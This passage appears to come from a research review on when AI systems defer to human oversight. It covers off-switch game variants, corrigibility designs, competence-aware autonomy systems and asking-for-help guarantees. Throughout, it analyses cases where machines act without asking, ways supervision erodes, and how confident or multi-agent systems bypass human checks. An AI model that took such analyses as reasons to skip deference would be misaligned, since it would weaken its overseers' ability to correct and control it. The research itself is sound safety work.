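Neth's more general objection is that once answers can mislead, whether a machine defers depends on its starting beliefs about human preferences, which are presumably just as hard to write down as a correct goal. He imagines Rob preparing to stop climate change with a method that turns the sky permanently orange. If Rob is confident enough and slightly doubts its reading of people, it goes ahead without asking. Neth doesn't estimate how often this would happen, but he sees no reason to think it would be rare. In both his argument and MIRI's, deference fails because the machine starts with the wrong beliefs.

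### Private information

In the hotel example, Alice knows everything that matters. Garber and colleagues study cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. In one case, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that works on only one version, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, discard it, or ask her whether to run it.

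| | Code made for version 1.0 | Code made for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average value over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

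The best plan has the assistant run code for version 1.0 without asking and ask only about code for version 2.0. She still refuses when she has 1.0 and agrees when she has 2.0, but her refusal now blocks only code that would crash her computer. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She is perfectly rational and knows something the assistant is unsure about, but the assistant still does better by sometimes not asking her.

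Giving the human more information can make the assistant ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when she sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about both kinds of code. When she sees the full number, the best plan is to ask about one kind and run the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also prove that letting the assistant send more messages can make it defer less. But if it can tell her everything it has observed, there is always a best plan in which it defers every time.

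In these examples the person gains, on average, when the assistant acts alone. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because the payoffs may leave out things she cares about, such as keeping control of her own computer. They say they don't know whether such cases are common outside their examples.

Other machines can have a similar effect. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that machines that would each defer alone may not defer as a group. Under the condition given earlier for an error-prone human, a machine with σ = 10 and β = 5 defers only while it expects its action to be worth between −10 and 10. Suppose two robots each expect their own action to be worth 5, so each would defer alone, but doing both actions adds a bonus of 8. If one robot is going to act, the other expects to add 13 by acting too, which is over the limit, so it also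 acts without asking. The same is true of the first robot, so neither has a reason to change. The problem disappears if the values add up with no bonus or penalty, but Agrawal and colleagues found that it returned in several cases where the values did not add up this way.

### Deference as a separate objective

Carey's fixed shutdown rule does not depend on uncertainty, but the rest of the machine's objective may give it a reason to get around the rule. Some researchers have therefore tried to make deference part of the objective, so that even a confident machine would defer.

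Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, begin by removing one cause of mistaken confidence. Developers often train AI systems by making people choose between two answers. Someone who can't rank the two, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate, may choose differently on different days. The machine then treats her as prone to error, which weakens its reason to defer to her. The paper proposes letting her leave the options unranked and having the machine learn several scales of value at once. The machine's deference still depends on its uncertainty, but it no longer treats her as unreliable because she can't rank the answers.

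For shutdown, the proposal puts the instruction ahead of the task. The machine compares its options first by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. A robot told to stop halfway through a delivery would score stopping as (1, 0) and finishing as (0, 1,000). It would stop, because the first number decides and no amount of task value can make up for disobeying. This ranking is called "non-Archimedean" because it lacks a property of ordinary arithmetic, in which enough small amounts always add up to more than a large one.

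The designer has to state this priority, since the authors consider it hard to learn from people's choices. The machine must also recognise an instruction when it receives one. The rule allows no trade-off between obedience and anything else. If the machine is unsure whether an action complies, even a tiny difference in that probability outweighs the whole value of the task. The rule also covers only orders that people give, so it would make a robot stop when someone shouted at it to stop, but would not make it ask before crossing in fog.

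Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a design that makes the machine ask for approval. The machine has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. It adds up its scores on these, with waiting weighted heavily enough that the lower objectives can't outweigh it. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, with a weight of 1, and the weights on waiting, truth and avoiding irreversible effects are 73, 42 and 41. If the machine acts without approval, its score for waiting falls from 1 to −1, a loss of 146. The most it could gain elsewhere is 145, made up of 84 from truth, 41 from avoiding irreversible effects and 20 from the task. It can gain nothing from the off switch, because waiting already keeps that working. The machine therefore waits, however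 sure it is about the task.

This design gives up autonomy. In the one-round version, the machine waits for approval whenever it can, even when the answer is obvious, as when a household robot asks before rinsing a plate. The design also needs a vigilant human who refuses any action that looks worse than doing nothing. Nayebi proves that a machine can meet all the conditions for accepting correction and still do harm on average, so the design gives little protection to an operator who approves everything.

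Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to machines that learn the five objectives imperfectly, but only if they value the next round at less than a tenth of this one. The extension requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is how much the machine values the next round relative to this one, and M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest task score. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than that objective's weight, and M is more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be below 0.1. A machine that values the next round so little has little reason to resist being switched off anyway. In the paperclip example, if learning took one round, the machine would value staying on at less than 10 and being off at 60. The limit on the probability of failure also grows at least tenfold with each added round.

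Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, want a machine that asks less often as it learns, without harming people. At each step, the machine chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can change the action or stop the machine only if it asks and she oversees, so she can't intervene when it chooses to act. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model settings where forcing a machine to stop is too expensive or impossible.

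They prove that if the machine gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the human does not lose, provided two conditions hold. First, each player's total value must be the sum of a shared part and a private part that the player's own choices can't affect. The machine's gain must then come from the shared part, which the human also receives. Second, the human's private part must not fall when the machine asks less, which rules out someone who benefits from the questions themselves.

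The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. In a simulated grid with lava that the machine had never encountered in training, the rate of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero as the two players learned. Asking and overseeing fell from about half of all steps to 28%. In a second test on 144 tasks with software tools, a language model played the human, so the results don't show how a real supervisor would behave.

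The guarantee covers the human's reward, not her ability to intervene. She benefits from greater autonomy only as far as the reward includes what she cares about, and someone has to list the unsafe actions in advance. If the list omits an unsafe action, both players learn to stop checking for it, because checking only lowers their reward. A supervisor might also value the system's questions for reasons outside the reward, such as staying in practice, in which case the second condition fails.

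Overman and Bayati also bound the human's loss when her reward and the machine's differ slightly. If each player's reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, a switch from asking to acting that benefits the machine can lower the human's total by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99, as in their grid training, and κ is 0.1, the same as their penalty for asking, the human could lose up to 40 points, compared with 50 for stepping into lava.

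## Theory: how a competence-aware system turns feedback into autonomy

Nayebi, like Overman and Bayati, writes a reason to defer into the machine's objective. The competence-aware systems behind the delivery robot instead have an objective that penalizes human help, and a separate list of what the system may do without that help. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues first published the model in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), and Basich and colleagues describe it at greater length in a 2022 account. The model comes from robotics and automated planning, and the 2022 account does not cite the off-switch game.

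### Costs, permissions and predictions

The system plans a route from a start to a goal at the lowest expected total cost. The usual way to add up the cost of a step is

cost of a step = w₁ × C + w₂ × μ + w₃ × ρ

C is the cost of the action itself, such as the time a manoeuvre takes. μ is the cost of operating at a given level of autonomy, such as the wait for a remote operator to answer a request. ρ is the cost to the person who helps, including her effort, her stress and the time she could have spent on other things. The designer chooses the weights. Help always adds to this sum, so the planner uses it only if it lowers the cost of the rest of the journey or if the rules require it.

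The autonomy profile, κ, contains those rules. It lists the levels of autonomy the system may use for each action in each situation. The feedback profile, λ, is the system's estimate of how likely the person is to approve, refuse, override or stay silent. In the simulations, λ starts as a uniform guess, and the system revises it as the person responds.

In this literature, a system's competence is the optimal level of autonomy for an action, given how the person actually responds, so it depends on both the machine and the person. A skilled robot with a nervous operator can have low competence, because frequent interventions may make a high level of autonomy worse than a lower one.

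### Overtaking a parked truck

The running example in the 2022 account is a self-driving car with a human driver on board. A parked truck blocks its lane. To pass it, the car must use the oncoming lane, which it can't see from behind the truck. The car can stop and wait, edge out for a better view, or pass.

Suppose κ at first allows only manual control and approval before each action. The car proposes each overtake, and the driver approves on clear days with little traffic but usually refuses otherwise. As λ improves, the planner can estimate the cost of each level, including levels κ does not yet allow.

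In Basich and colleagues' simulated town, the driver's involvement costs 10 under manual control, 2 for an approval, 1 for supervision and nothing at the highest level of autonomy. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10. The table applies these figures to one overtaking manoeuvre. It leaves out the cost of the driving itself and assumes that the car hands over to the driver after a refusal.

| Chance that the driver objects | Manual control | Approval first | Supervision | No human involvement |
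|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 8.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 95% | 10 | 14.35 | 10.5 | 0 |

On clear days the driver almost always agrees, so supervision would cost 1.5 instead of 2.65, and the car requests permission to overtake under supervision. If she grants it, the car passes trucks without asking, but she still watches. After more drives in which she rarely takes the wheel, it requests permission to overtake unsupervised. In the paper's example, this request covers overtaking by day, with clear visibility and sparse traffic. If she agrees, the car no longer needs supervision in those conditions. At dusk or on a busy street, it keeps its earlier levels of autonomy.

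The last column is zero even when the driver would object 95% of the time, because the simulation assumes that nobody overrides the car at the highest level. Her objections therefore add no penalty at that level, and the car always calculates the lowest penalty for driving unsupervised unless its own model of the road predicts trouble. The paper treats manual control as the right level wherever she would object, so only κ keeps the car under manual control in those cases.

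Approval is not always practical. When Basich and colleagues simulated the truck manoeuvre in detail, they removed the approval level because the car makes decisions every second or so, and a prompt before each one could be dangerous. The simulated car could only drive under supervision, hand over control or, with permission, drive unsupervised.

### How the system gains permission

The system adds levels to κ through gated exploration. It occasionally picks a level already in κ or one next to it, favouring levels with a lower expected cost. If the level is new, the system must ask the person, and it adds the level for that action in that situation only if they agree. The car therefore can't jump from approval to no supervision in one request.

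Basich and colleagues call a system level-safe if κ contains only levels that the person would allow. Writing κ₀ for the profile at the start, κₜ for the profile at a later time t, and κ_H for the person's own limits, they prove that

if κ₀ ⊆ κ_H, then κₜ ⊆ κ_H at every later time.

The proof is short. Any level in κₜ that was not in κ₀ was added through a request that the person approved. She approves only levels she allows, so the added level lies within κ_H.

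This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because κ_H includes every level the person would allow with any probability above zero. Suppose the driver would never knowingly permit unsupervised overtaking in fog, but 5% of the time she misreads the request and agrees. That level of autonomy then counts as within her limits. A refusal also doesn't change κ, so the system can make the same request again. With a 5% chance of a mistaken yes each time, the chance of at least one passes 50% at the 14th request and 90% at the 45th.

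The guarantee also depends on a safe starting profile. The 2022 account acknowledges that developers who try to be cautious can still overestimate a system's competence from early tests. None of the simulations had a person decide whether to add the highest level of autonomy. The program added it once the estimated chance of an override fell below 15%, or below 5% for the truck manoeuvre, so the simulations provide no evidence about how carefully people would answer requests to add it.

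### Permission and incentive

The planner minimizes cost only over plans that use levels in κ, so it cannot choose a forbidden level, however much cost that would save and however confident the system is. Suppose the law bars the car from driving itself near a school, and a truck is parked outside the gates. The car may be certain that it can pass safely and that the driver would agree, but it still hands over to her. In the off-switch game, a machine with the same certainty would have no reason to wait for the driver, and a small chance that she was wrong would give it a reason to act alone.

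κ can also work in the other direction. One of the paper's examples is an ethical rule that stops the car from starting a handover to a drowsy driver.

Carey's fixed shutdown rule failed when a faulty machine could reach its goal by a route where the switch did not work. κ applies everywhere, so the car can't escape it by taking a detour. The planner's penalty for using human help still gives it a reason to avoid places where κ requires a person, and the simulated car did learn to drive around the centre of town. That was sensible, because those streets were full of pedestrians and blind corners. But the same penalty would send the car around an easy street if a rule required supervision there and the detour was short enough.

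### When more feedback is worth nothing

The designers judge whether the system has learned enough by the value of information, which is how much one more human response is expected to improve the choice of autonomy level.

Suppose the car thinks it equally likely that the driver always objects to overtaking in rain and that she never does. Under the costs above, supervision costs 11 if she always objects and 1 if she never does, an average of 6. Manual control costs 10, so the car should overtake under supervision. If she overrides, it learns to hand over from then on, which saves 1 each time. The chance that she overrides is 50%, so observing her next response saves an expected 0.5 for every later truck in the rain. After many drives without an override, the car might put the chance that she always objects at 0.1%, and the expected saving would then be 0.001 per truck.

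Basich and colleagues prove that this value falls towards zero in every situation if the system keeps encountering them all and the person's pattern of response stays the same. Once the value is below a small threshold in every situation, the system stops exploring and always uses the lowest-cost level in κ.

The system stops asking for new permissions, but it still asks for approval of particular actions wherever approval is the best level it is allowed to use. A driver who has refused to go beyond approval will therefore keep getting these requests. In the simulations, however, approval and supervision are never the best level once λ is accurate, because the car can then predict whether the driver will object. If it predicts an objection, it hands over control, and otherwise it acts alone.

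Growing confidence can therefore increase human involvement as well as reduce it. A car that has learned that its driver always takes over on snowy nights gives her control at the start. The intermediate level of autonomy, where the car proposes an action and the person checks it, disappears.

### What happens when something changes

The 2022 account describes some limits in κ as tentative and open to updating, but the published rule only adds levels and never removes them. The proof of level-safety does not need a removal step because it assumes the person's limits are fixed. Suppose the driver has a near miss with an oncoming motorcycle and decides she no longer wants the car to overtake unsupervised. κ now contains a level she does not allow, and gated exploration cannot remove it, so someone would have to edit κ by hand.

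A larger κ gives the planner more options but does not force the car to use more autonomy. If the driver began to override the car often, λ would change and the planner might return to manual control. But this requires feedback. In the delivery-robot paper by Basich and colleagues, the robot can receive an override only under supervision, and the highest level produces no feedback. In the 2022 account, overrides are possible at that level but expected to be rarer, perhaps nonexistent. If the car's brakes wore or the council put a bus stop just beyond the bend, a watching driver would respond differently, but since nobody has to watch, λ may stay as it was when supervision ended.

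Even under supervision, the estimate changes slowly after a long record without overrides. If λ were the share of past manoeuvres that ended in an override, then after 200 without one, the driver would have to override 36 in a row to push it above 15%. This is only a rough illustration, because the simulations used a more flexible statistical method.

Silence is also ambiguous, because the system records "no feedback" whether the supervisor is attentive and content or looking at her phone. Either way, the system lowers its estimate of how often she will override it and moves closer to requesting the next level of autonomy, so her inattention counts as evidence that it needs less supervision.

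Designers could reduce these problems by making permissions expire or by requiring an occasional supervised drive. With the costs above, supervising one overtaking manoeuvre in twenty would add about 0.05 to the average cost per manoeuvre. The planner would not schedule these drives itself, because it estimates that it would learn almost nothing from them.

### A person who trusts too much

Since competence depends on the person's responses, a system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". Basich and colleagues make this point about people who underrate a system and so hold it back, but the definition applies equally to people who overrate one. Suppose the driver wrongly believes that the car's sensors can see around the truck, so she never overrides it and grants every request. The car then operates at its competence, in the technical sense, and is level-safe, while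 it pulls out blind into oncoming traffic.

The model excludes this case by assuming that the person understands the system well enough to prevent any action it can't perform. The authors defend the assumption by arguing that training and standard criteria for feedback can improve people's judgment, and that other researchers study how machines detect and recover from failures. In the delivery-robot paper, they admit that the assumption may not hold in practice. They propose new signals that would let a person say she doesn't know, so that the robot would gather more information before it acts.

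They also assume that the person's responses follow a fixed pattern from the start. The 2022 account acknowledges that this may be unrealistic, because people respond differently as they get to know a system. It argues that their responses will stabilize as long as the system's abilities stay the same, and that early mistakes will then have less and less effect on the estimate. This is reasonable for a new driver who is learning what the car can do. But a person can also settle into approving everything, and nothing in the mathematics distinguishes that pattern from any other.

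Later models drop some of these assumptions. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) models the human's condition as changing, and describes a system that chooses at every moment whether the human or the AI should have control. Basich's 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the competence-aware model to several operators whose states vary, and reports that the same theoretical guarantees hold. Such a system could learn to expect different answers when an operator is tired. The guarantees still concern what people allow, so they don't cover an operator who is alert but mistaken.

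### Comparison with the off-switch game

Both models treat a person's input as information, and in both its value shrinks as the machine learns.

| | Off-switch game | Competence-aware system |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine is unsure about | What the action is worth to the person | How the person will respond |
| When her input loses its value | When the machine knows whether the action is good or bad | When another response would not change the level it uses |
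| Whether the machine may bypass her | Always | Only where κ includes a level that doesn't involve her |
| What her mistakes do | Give the machine a reason to stop deferring | Become part of the pattern that the machine predicts |

A competence-aware system and the robot in the off-switch game can also be certain of different things. A competence-aware car may predict with complete accuracy that its driver refuses to overtake on a particular road without knowing why. In the off-switch game, knowing the human's answer matters only for what it implies about the value of the action.

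This difference affects the value of supervision. In the off-switch game, deferring has value only because a person's refusal is evidence that the action is bad. A competence-aware system predicts the person's response separately from the action's outcome, and both predictions depend only on the situation as the system describes it. If that description doesn't include whether a car is about to come around the bend, the system predicts the same chance of an override either way.

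Suppose the car estimates a 0.1% chance of a collision, and a collision has a penalty of 2,000. The driver overrides the car 5% of the time, and manual driving is safe.

No supervision: 0.001 × 2,000 = 2

Supervision, if her overrides are unrelated to the danger: 1 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.4

Supervision, if her overrides include every dangerous case: 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5

A machine reasoning as in the off-switch game would keep a driver who catches the dangerous cases, because 1.5 is less than 2. The competence-aware planner calculates 3.4 instead of 1.5, which is more than 2, so it drives without her if κ allows it. It treats her overrides like the lightning that sometimes switches off the machine in the off-switch game.

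Basich and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the system's model of the road is "sufficiently correct" wherever the person allows it to act alone. They also designed the basic model for situations that the system can observe fully, so the driver sees nothing of the bend that the system can't. The 2022 account leaves partly hidden situations to future work, and the dissertation describes an extension to them. A supervisor has little to add where the system's model is sufficiently correct, but where it isn't, κ may be all that keeps her involved.

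### The designers' reply

The designers consider it acceptable for the system to consult people less often as it learns. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes necessary reliance on people, which comes from the system's limited ability, from unnecessary reliance, which comes from its limited information. Learning is supposed to remove only the unnecessary kind. If the road model rates going alone as dangerous enough to justify taking the driver's time, the planner hands over to the driver no matter how much it has learned.

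κ can also hold fixed legal, ethical and technical rules that should never loosen, such as no autonomous driving in school zones or in snow that interferes with the sensors. For the tentative limits, the 2022 account recommends starting with tight ones where failure would be serious, as near pedestrians, in poor visibility or at large junctions, and looser ones on a quiet highway. The system does not need to know the reasons for a limit. Its designers consider this an advantage, since people can then protect it from hazards it cannot detect, such as black ice.

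This works well for any hazard that somebody has anticipated. A fixed rule that the delivery robot must get approval in fog would prevent the failure on the first foggy morning, whatever the robot had learned over a term of clear mornings, as long as it could detect fog. But the robot would keep asking in fog even after it had become able to cross safely. Basich and colleagues warn that a profile that is too strict can permanently rule out the best plan.

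They also note that designers can sometimes leave κ open and rely on the person to override anything unacceptable. This moves the work of keeping the system safe from the designer to the operator, who must watch at every level where the system might go wrong.

Fixed rules protect less well against hazards that nobody has listed. A driver who permits unsupervised overtaking "by day, with clear visibility and sparse traffic" probably has an ordinary road in mind. But her permission also covers a clear, quiet day when a funeral procession is coming the other way or a flood has washed out the far lane, if the car's description of the situation has no term for either.

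## Theory: what feedback can teach about rare and unfamiliar situations

Feedback can reveal a hazard that nobody has listed if the supervisor steps in when the hazard appears. Rarer hazards take longer to appear, so a long run without an override may mean only that one has not come up yet.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the delivery robot crosses a road n times under supervision and the operator never overrides it. If the chance of an override is p each time and the crossings are independent, such a run has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that the run leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

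(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 crossings without an override, the override rate could still be about 1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to software that must fail less than once in a billion runs, and calculates that it would take about three billion runs without a failure to show this by testing alone.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers how many clean approvals an AI agent needs before it may act without review. After ten clean approvals, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%, at 95% confidence. This is an upper bound, and a reasonable guess would be lower. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh action fails is 1 in 12.

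How long supervision should last depends on the stakes. Suppose a disaster is 10,000 times as bad as the burden of supervising one crossing, and the operator would prevent every disaster by overriding the robot. Supervision is then worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster on an unsupervised crossing is above 1 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is lower takes about 30,000 clean crossings, or more than eight years at ten a day. A robot that relied on its average estimate of the danger would end supervision sooner. If it began by treating every rate of disaster as equally likely, its estimate after n clean crossings would be 1/(n + 2), which falls below 1 in 10,000 after about 10,000 crossings.

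The simulations of competence-aware systems used much less evidence. The program allowed unsupervised overtaking only if the estimated override rate was below 5%, and about 60 trials without an override are enough to put even the upper bound on that rate below 5%. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, the simulated car learned the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of situations from fewer than 60 feedback signals in total. The paper describes learning from so few signals as desirable for a dangerous manoeuvre that a car may rarely need. But 60 signals could not reveal a 1-in-10,000 danger even if they all came from the same situation.

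This is only a problem if the system has to learn about danger from feedback. Basich and colleagues assume that the system starts with a "well-defined and fully-specified model of its domain" and uses feedback only to learn how the person responds. If that model contains the right chance of a car coming around the bend, the planner can properly account for the risk of a collision before the first drive. The 30,000 trials matter where the model leaves something out, and Basich and colleagues write that nobody can model the open world completely. The trials also matter for a software agent that has no model of outcomes and gains permissions by accumulating approvals.

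Even 30,000 clean trials may not be enough, because real trials are rarely independent. If a robot crosses a road on clear mornings for a whole term, its record is closer to one trial repeated many times. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* adds that if a reviewer has been rejecting the bad actions, a clean run is evidence about the reviewer and not about the agent. For example, if the operator refuses every crossing where a lorry hides the road, the robot's clean record contains no information about how it would cross behind one. Even a low failure rate also adds up once supervision ends. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 unattended actions has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure.

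The conclusion also depends on what the assessor believed at the start. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four sets of starting beliefs about a self-driving car's software. All four lead to the same bound on the failure rate as long as the software has not failed, but they lead to very different conclusions after one failure. Under one of them, no amount of further failure-free driving would restore the assessor's confidence.

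### Unvisited and misrecognised situations

A system may recognise a rare situation as different but have little experience with it, or it may mistake the situation for a familiar one. Feedback from ordinary situations affects these two cases in opposite ways.

The robot in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* classifies each crosswalk as having no traffic, light traffic or heavy traffic. At crosswalks and doors, its autonomy profile κ initially allows only manual control and approval before each action. Suppose traffic on the robot's campus is heavy only on graduation day. The operator's approvals during the year have loosened the limits for light traffic, but gated exploration adds a permission only for the situation the operator agreed to. On graduation day the robot stops at the kerb and asks the operator, however confident it has become in light traffic.

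On the first foggy morning, the same robot classifies the crosswalk as having light traffic, because it doesn't register visibility.

| | What the robot registers | Limits that apply | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First heavy traffic | A situation it has not met | The cautious starting limits | Asks |
| First fog | Light traffic, which it has met hundreds of times | Whatever it earned on clear mornings | Crosses alone |

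In the first case, inexperience protects people only if two conditions hold. First, the system must not extend permissions from one situation to another. In the car simulation, the designers limited this because the manoeuvre was so dangerous, so approval to edge out when an oncoming car was far away did not apply at other distances. Second, the starting limits must be cautious in the right places. The delivery robot needs no human involvement wherever it registers no obstacle, so if workers dig a trench across a path overnight and the robot's sensors miss it, the robot has full autonomy there from the first day.

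The designers discuss a milder case of misrecognition. A robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and it can't tell which kind it is facing. The operator consistently approves push doors and refuses pull doors, but her answers look random to the robot. The designers reply that the system will still converge to its competence, which may be low. This is reassuring if both kinds of door are common, because frequent refusals keep the robot at a cautious level. If only one door in a thousand needs pulling, the operator refuses so rarely that the robot soon stops asking.

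Rare fog has the same effect on a planner that weighs costs correctly. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 is foggy, the chance of a disaster is 5% in fog and zero otherwise, and the other costs are unchanged.

| Rule | Average cost per crossing |
|---|---|
| Never supervise | 0.001 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 0.5 |
| Always supervise | 1 |
| Supervise only in fog | 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 |

A robot that can't detect fog has to choose between the first two rules, and never supervising has the lower loss, even though supervision on a foggy morning would prevent a loss of 500 and add a loss of 1. A robot that can detect fog could follow the third rule, which has 1/500 of the loss of never supervising.

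Basich and colleagues (2022) propose a partial remedy called iterative state space refinement. The system uses the person's feedback to identify features that she considers and it does not, and gradually divides its situations more finely. A robot with a camera might discover that the person is more likely to refuse a crossing in fog. But it needs some refusals in fog to learn this, and it won't get them if it already crosses without supervision.

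Experience in one setting can count partly towards another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a new operating area. In that example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area count as about 120 in the new one, even though adverse conditions are less common in the new area. A robot that can't tell fog from clear weather counts experience in one as full experience in the other.

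The proof that a competence-aware system reaches its best level of autonomy in every situation assumes that each situation keeps recurring, so that none is "starved". Learning can itself break this assumption. When the simulated delivery robot made the same trip every time, it settled on a route and stopped visiting most of the campus. In the car simulation, about 10% of situations never came up, or came up too rarely for the system to learn the best level. The paper counts these situations as a shortfall, but they may be the safest for oversight, since the starting limits are likely still in place there.

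### Asking for help with a guarantee

A competence-aware system asks for help when its permissions or its costs require it to. Some theorists have studied machines that decide for themselves when to ask and still have a proof of safety. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers a machine that makes a long series of decisions, any of which could cause irreparable harm. In each round it sees a situation, then either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do.

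The machine aims to avoid catastrophe in every round, and its chance of doing so is the product of each action's chance of avoiding it. The machine never observes these chances, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through every round minus its own. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per round shrink to zero, which allows any number of catastrophes if they become rare enough. Here, the total regret must approach zero instead.

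The first result is that for any machine that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1. In those environments, the machine is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, while the mentor would be safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right answer, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

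For example, suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the machine asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, so the machine has to guess in about 900,000 rounds, and about half of its guesses are wrong. In the proof, each wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. After 450,000 wrong guesses, the machine's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 75,000.

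The positive result also assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. Under this assumption, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and share of rounds spent asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. The algorithm occasionally asks the mentor at random, which teaches it to predict the mentor and limits its wrong predictions. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering.

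The distance rule limits the harm from each wrong prediction. It relies on "local generalisation", the assumption that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what she would do now. Copying adds at most L × r to the danger, where r is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. Once the machine has asked about enough situations, nearly every new one is close to one of them, so it needs to ask less often.

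*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives settings for its algorithm. With a million rounds, situations that differ in one feature, and L = 1, the machine asks at random in about 32,000 rounds, which keeps its wrong predictions to about 32, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors here and below. It also asks whenever the nearest relevant example is more than 0.001 away, so each wrong prediction adds at most 0.001 to the danger, for a total of about 0.03. With a trillion rounds, the share of rounds spent asking and the added danger both fall to about 0.1%.

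With more features, the situations are harder to cover, and the guarantee weakens quickly. The table gives the same formula's values for a million rounds, again without the extra factors.

| Features that distinguish situations | Share of rounds spent asking, and added danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 53% |

The paper acknowledges that in high dimensions the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of rounds. It predicts that starting with a set of recorded examples would help considerably.

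The 2025 paper also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to doing a job well when mistakes are permanent. Without help this is impossible in general. If one unmarked door leads to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, the machine has no way to know which to open. Plaut and colleagues compare the machine with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows her own path, so a machine that falls into a trap early is still judged against her results, even if it then does as well as the trap allows. They prove that the machine's average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both approach zero. Two earlier guarantees, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, assumed a finite number of possible situations, so a machine with enough time could ask about each one. A robot in the real world can't do this, because it never encounters exactly the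 same situation twice.

The guarantees depend on how the machine measures similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a machine that compared only sizes would wrongly treat them as alike. The researchers reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the machine needs only the distances, not the description itself. They acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building one is a major open problem. A robot that counts only vehicles would put a foggy morning at distance zero from a clear one with the same number of vehicles, so it wouldn't ask for help, and the theorem wouldn't cover the case.

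### Pessimism about what has never happened

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs no measure of distance. The agent keeps many theories about how the world works and updates the probability of each from experience. It considers the most probable theories, enough to cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. If every plan's worst case is as bad as possible, it hands the decision to a mentor. It also hands over decisions at random, more often when the mentor might do much better.

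Suppose the delivery robot has never crossed in fog. One of its theories matches the truth exactly until the first crossing in fog, after which every reward is zero forever. Ten thousand crossings in clear weather fit this theory and the truth equally well, so the theory's probability relative to the truth never falls. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering it. When fog arrives, the worst case for crossing is zero reward from then on, so the agent chooses another plan or hands control to the mentor.

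Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, the agent will never cause a given kind of event before the mentor has. This holds without anyone telling the agent about fog or defining a disaster. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of consulting her approaches zero. In the off-switch game, experience can remove a machine's reason to defer. This agent keeps some doubts however clean its record, because they concern events that have not yet happened.

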